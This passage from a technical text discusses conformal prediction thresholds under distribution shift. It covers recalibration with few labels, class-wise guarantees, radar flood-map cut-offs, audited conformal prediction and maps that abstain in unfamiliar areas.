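A new threshold isn't always better than the old one. In the second valley, the old threshold gives coverage about five points below 90%. A threshold set from nine labels would typically miss 90% by more than that, and one set from 50 labels by only slightly less. Clustered labels also carry less information than the same number of independent ones. With the clusters of 20 and the correlation of 0.3 used earlier, a threshold set from 900 cells gives coverage with a standard deviation of 2.6 points.

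Han and colleagues found a similar trade-off in video recordings of 60 human actions. With 19 target labels per class, new class thresholds covered the weakest tenth of classes 75.7% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the old thresholds. The new thresholds performed better than the old ones starting at about 42 labels per class.

These thresholds reach 90% only on average over possible samples. Han and colleagues also give a stricter procedure, which ensures with a chosen confidence that every class has at least 90% coverage. For K classes and confidence 1 − δ, the threshold for a class is finite only if its number of labels m satisfies

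0.9^m ≤ δ/(2K)

With two classes and 95% confidence, the minimum is 42 labelled events and 42 labelled non-events. If 2% of cells have an event, finding 42 events takes about 2,100 randomly chosen cells. At this minimum, q is the largest nonconformity score in the class, so the sets are likely to be large. In the test with 60 actions, the minimum was 74 labels per class. With 79 labels, the stricter sets were 4.4 times as large as ordinary ones, and with 149 they were still 2.3 times as large.

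#### Recalibrating radar flood maps

In *Conformal Risk Control for Sentinel-1 Flood Maps under Event Shift*, Nisfer, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) tested radar maps of ten floods. They trained a neural network on satellite radar images from before and after each flood, leaving out one flood at a time. They set the cut-off so that the map should miss at most 10% of the water in an image on average. The labels also include permanent rivers and lakes as water.

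The cut-offs from the other floods did not transfer well. For eight of the ten floods the cut-off was zero, so the map marked every valid pixel as flooded. The area wrongly marked as flooded was 3 to 21 times the area of actual water. For the other two floods the cut-off was just above zero, and the maps missed 17% of the water in an average image in Somalia and 20% in Nigeria, though Nigeria had only four images.

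For nine of the floods, Nisfer and colleagues then reset the cut-off with labelled images from the flood itself. They repeated each test with 30 random selections of images per flood. Here one label means a whole image of 512 by 512 pixels. With n images, the average share of water missed in those images can be at most 0.1 − 0.9/n, which is 1% for ten images, 5.5% for twenty and 8.2% for fifty.

| Labelled images | Floods in the main comparison | Selections that met the 10% limit with a cut-off above zero |
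|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 2 of 210 |
| 20 | 5 | 12 of 150 |
| 50 | 3 | 24 of 90 |

With ten images, nearly every selection met the limit, but almost always by marking everything as water. With fifty images, all 24 successes were in Paraguay, while the cut-offs for India and the United States stayed at zero. Even in Paraguay the maps were rough, with a median overlap between marked and actual water of 27% of their combined area.

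The spacing of the cut-offs may be part of the problem. The smallest one above zero was 1/512, or about 0.002, close to the values Dayan needed for wildfires, so a finer scale might have found useful cut-offs in some cases. Where a finer scale would not help, the network's scores do not separate water from land well enough in the new flood, and no cut-off can fix that. Nisfer and colleagues did not test whether retraining the network on the same labels would work better.

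### Audited conformal prediction

Target labels can also help to identify where the old classifier goes wrong. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, train a second model, the audit model, for this purpose. With two labels, the method has five steps:

1. Divide the labelled target places at random into two parts.
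2. For each place in one part, record whether the old classifier's preferred label was correct.
3. Train the audit model to predict r(x), the probability that the old classifier is correct at a place with features x.
4. Give r(x) as the new score for the label that the old classifier prefers, and 1 − r(x) for the other label.
5. Use the new scores and the other part of the target data to compute q, then form prediction sets as usual.

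In the Himachal Pradesh example, the old classifier scores a riverside cell at 0.1 and so predicts "no flood". If the audit model estimates that this prediction is correct at only 60% of such cells below glacial lakes, the cell's new flood score is 0.4. The audit model can use different features from the old classifier, so an analyst could add the distance to the nearest glacial lake.

Average coverage in the target region is at least 90% after any shift, even if the audit model is poor, because the data in step 5 all come from the target region. A second version also guarantees coverage in groups defined by r(x), such as places where r(x) is above or below 0.7. Since r(x) is an estimate, the guarantee is weaker for places where the old classifier is truly unreliable. It falls by 1.1 times the share of all places in the wrong group, divided by the share that is truly unreliable. If 20% of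 all places are unreliable and 5% of all places are in the wrong group, the guarantee falls by 27.5 points to 62.5%.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on tumour images, 90% from the hospital that supplied the training data and 10% from another. They used between 200 and 2,000 labels. Every method reached 90% coverage on average, but ordinary recalibration had much lower coverage on images where the old classifier was unreliable. The audited versions improved coverage on those images while keeping the sets about the same size. A retrained classifier gave larger sets and did not separate reliable from unreliable cases. Results were similar for everyday-object photographs, a tenth of which had very low contrast.

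In these tests most of the target data still resembled the training data, whereas a new catchment could differ everywhere. Rare events are also a problem. If an analyst labels 500 random cells and 2% have an event, each half of the data contains about five events. If the old classifier predicts "no event" almost everywhere, those five events are nearly all the mistakes available for training the audit model. Zhou and colleagues name very small samples as the method's main limitation. With so few events, an analyst would probably do better to use all the labels to set the threshold.

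### Leaving parts of the map blank

A map can also abstain, giving no prediction where the features are too unlike the training data. Li, Matgen and Chini (2026) did this for radar flood maps in *Quantifying and Communicating Uncertainty in SAR-Based Flood Mapping via Density-Aware Neural Networks*. Their network estimates how densely the training data surround each input and abstains where the density is low, while the remaining inputs get prediction sets.

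The density measure ranked an unfamiliar input as more unfamiliar than a familiar one in 92% of comparisons, against 60% for a group of separately trained networks. Abstaining reduced the average share of water missed from 36.9% to 28.5%, still far above the 5% risk level used in these tests. For familiar inputs, using prediction sets instead of single labels reduced the share of wrong results from 4.4% to 1.6%. Nisfer and colleagues point out that the risk exceeded its limit in some complex scenes that did not match the calibration data.

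In *Integrating AI-derived SAR Flood Extent Map Uncertainties in Remote Sensing Data Assimilation*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) fed flood maps of this kind into a hydraulic model of the Ohio River for the floods of February and April 2025, and errors in water level fell significantly. Gaps matter less here than in a planning map, because the hydraulic model can still calculate water levels where the radar map is blank.

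The coverage of an abstaining map depends on how the analyst counts the blank cells. Suppose 30% of a region is blank. If the analyst treats the blank cells as two-label sets, which always contain the outcome, 90% coverage for the whole region means only 86% for the cells with a prediction. To guarantee 90% for the cells with a prediction, the analyst has to fix the abstention rule in advance and compute q only from calibration places that the rule would not leave blank.

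In a new region, this guarantee holds only if the cells that pass the rule are exchangeable with the calibration places that pass it. The analyst can reweight for a different mix of features in those cells, but not for a different event probability at the same features. The two valleys have identical features, so the rule would treat them alike, and coverage in the second would still be 84.8% if no cells were blank.

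The guarantee doesn't cover events in the blank area either. If 60 of 100 floods happen there, the 90% coverage applies only to the places where the other 40 happened and to places that have a prediction and stayed dry. The map should show blank cells as a separate class, and the legend should give their area and the share of events that fell in such cells when the analyst tested the map on held-out catchments.
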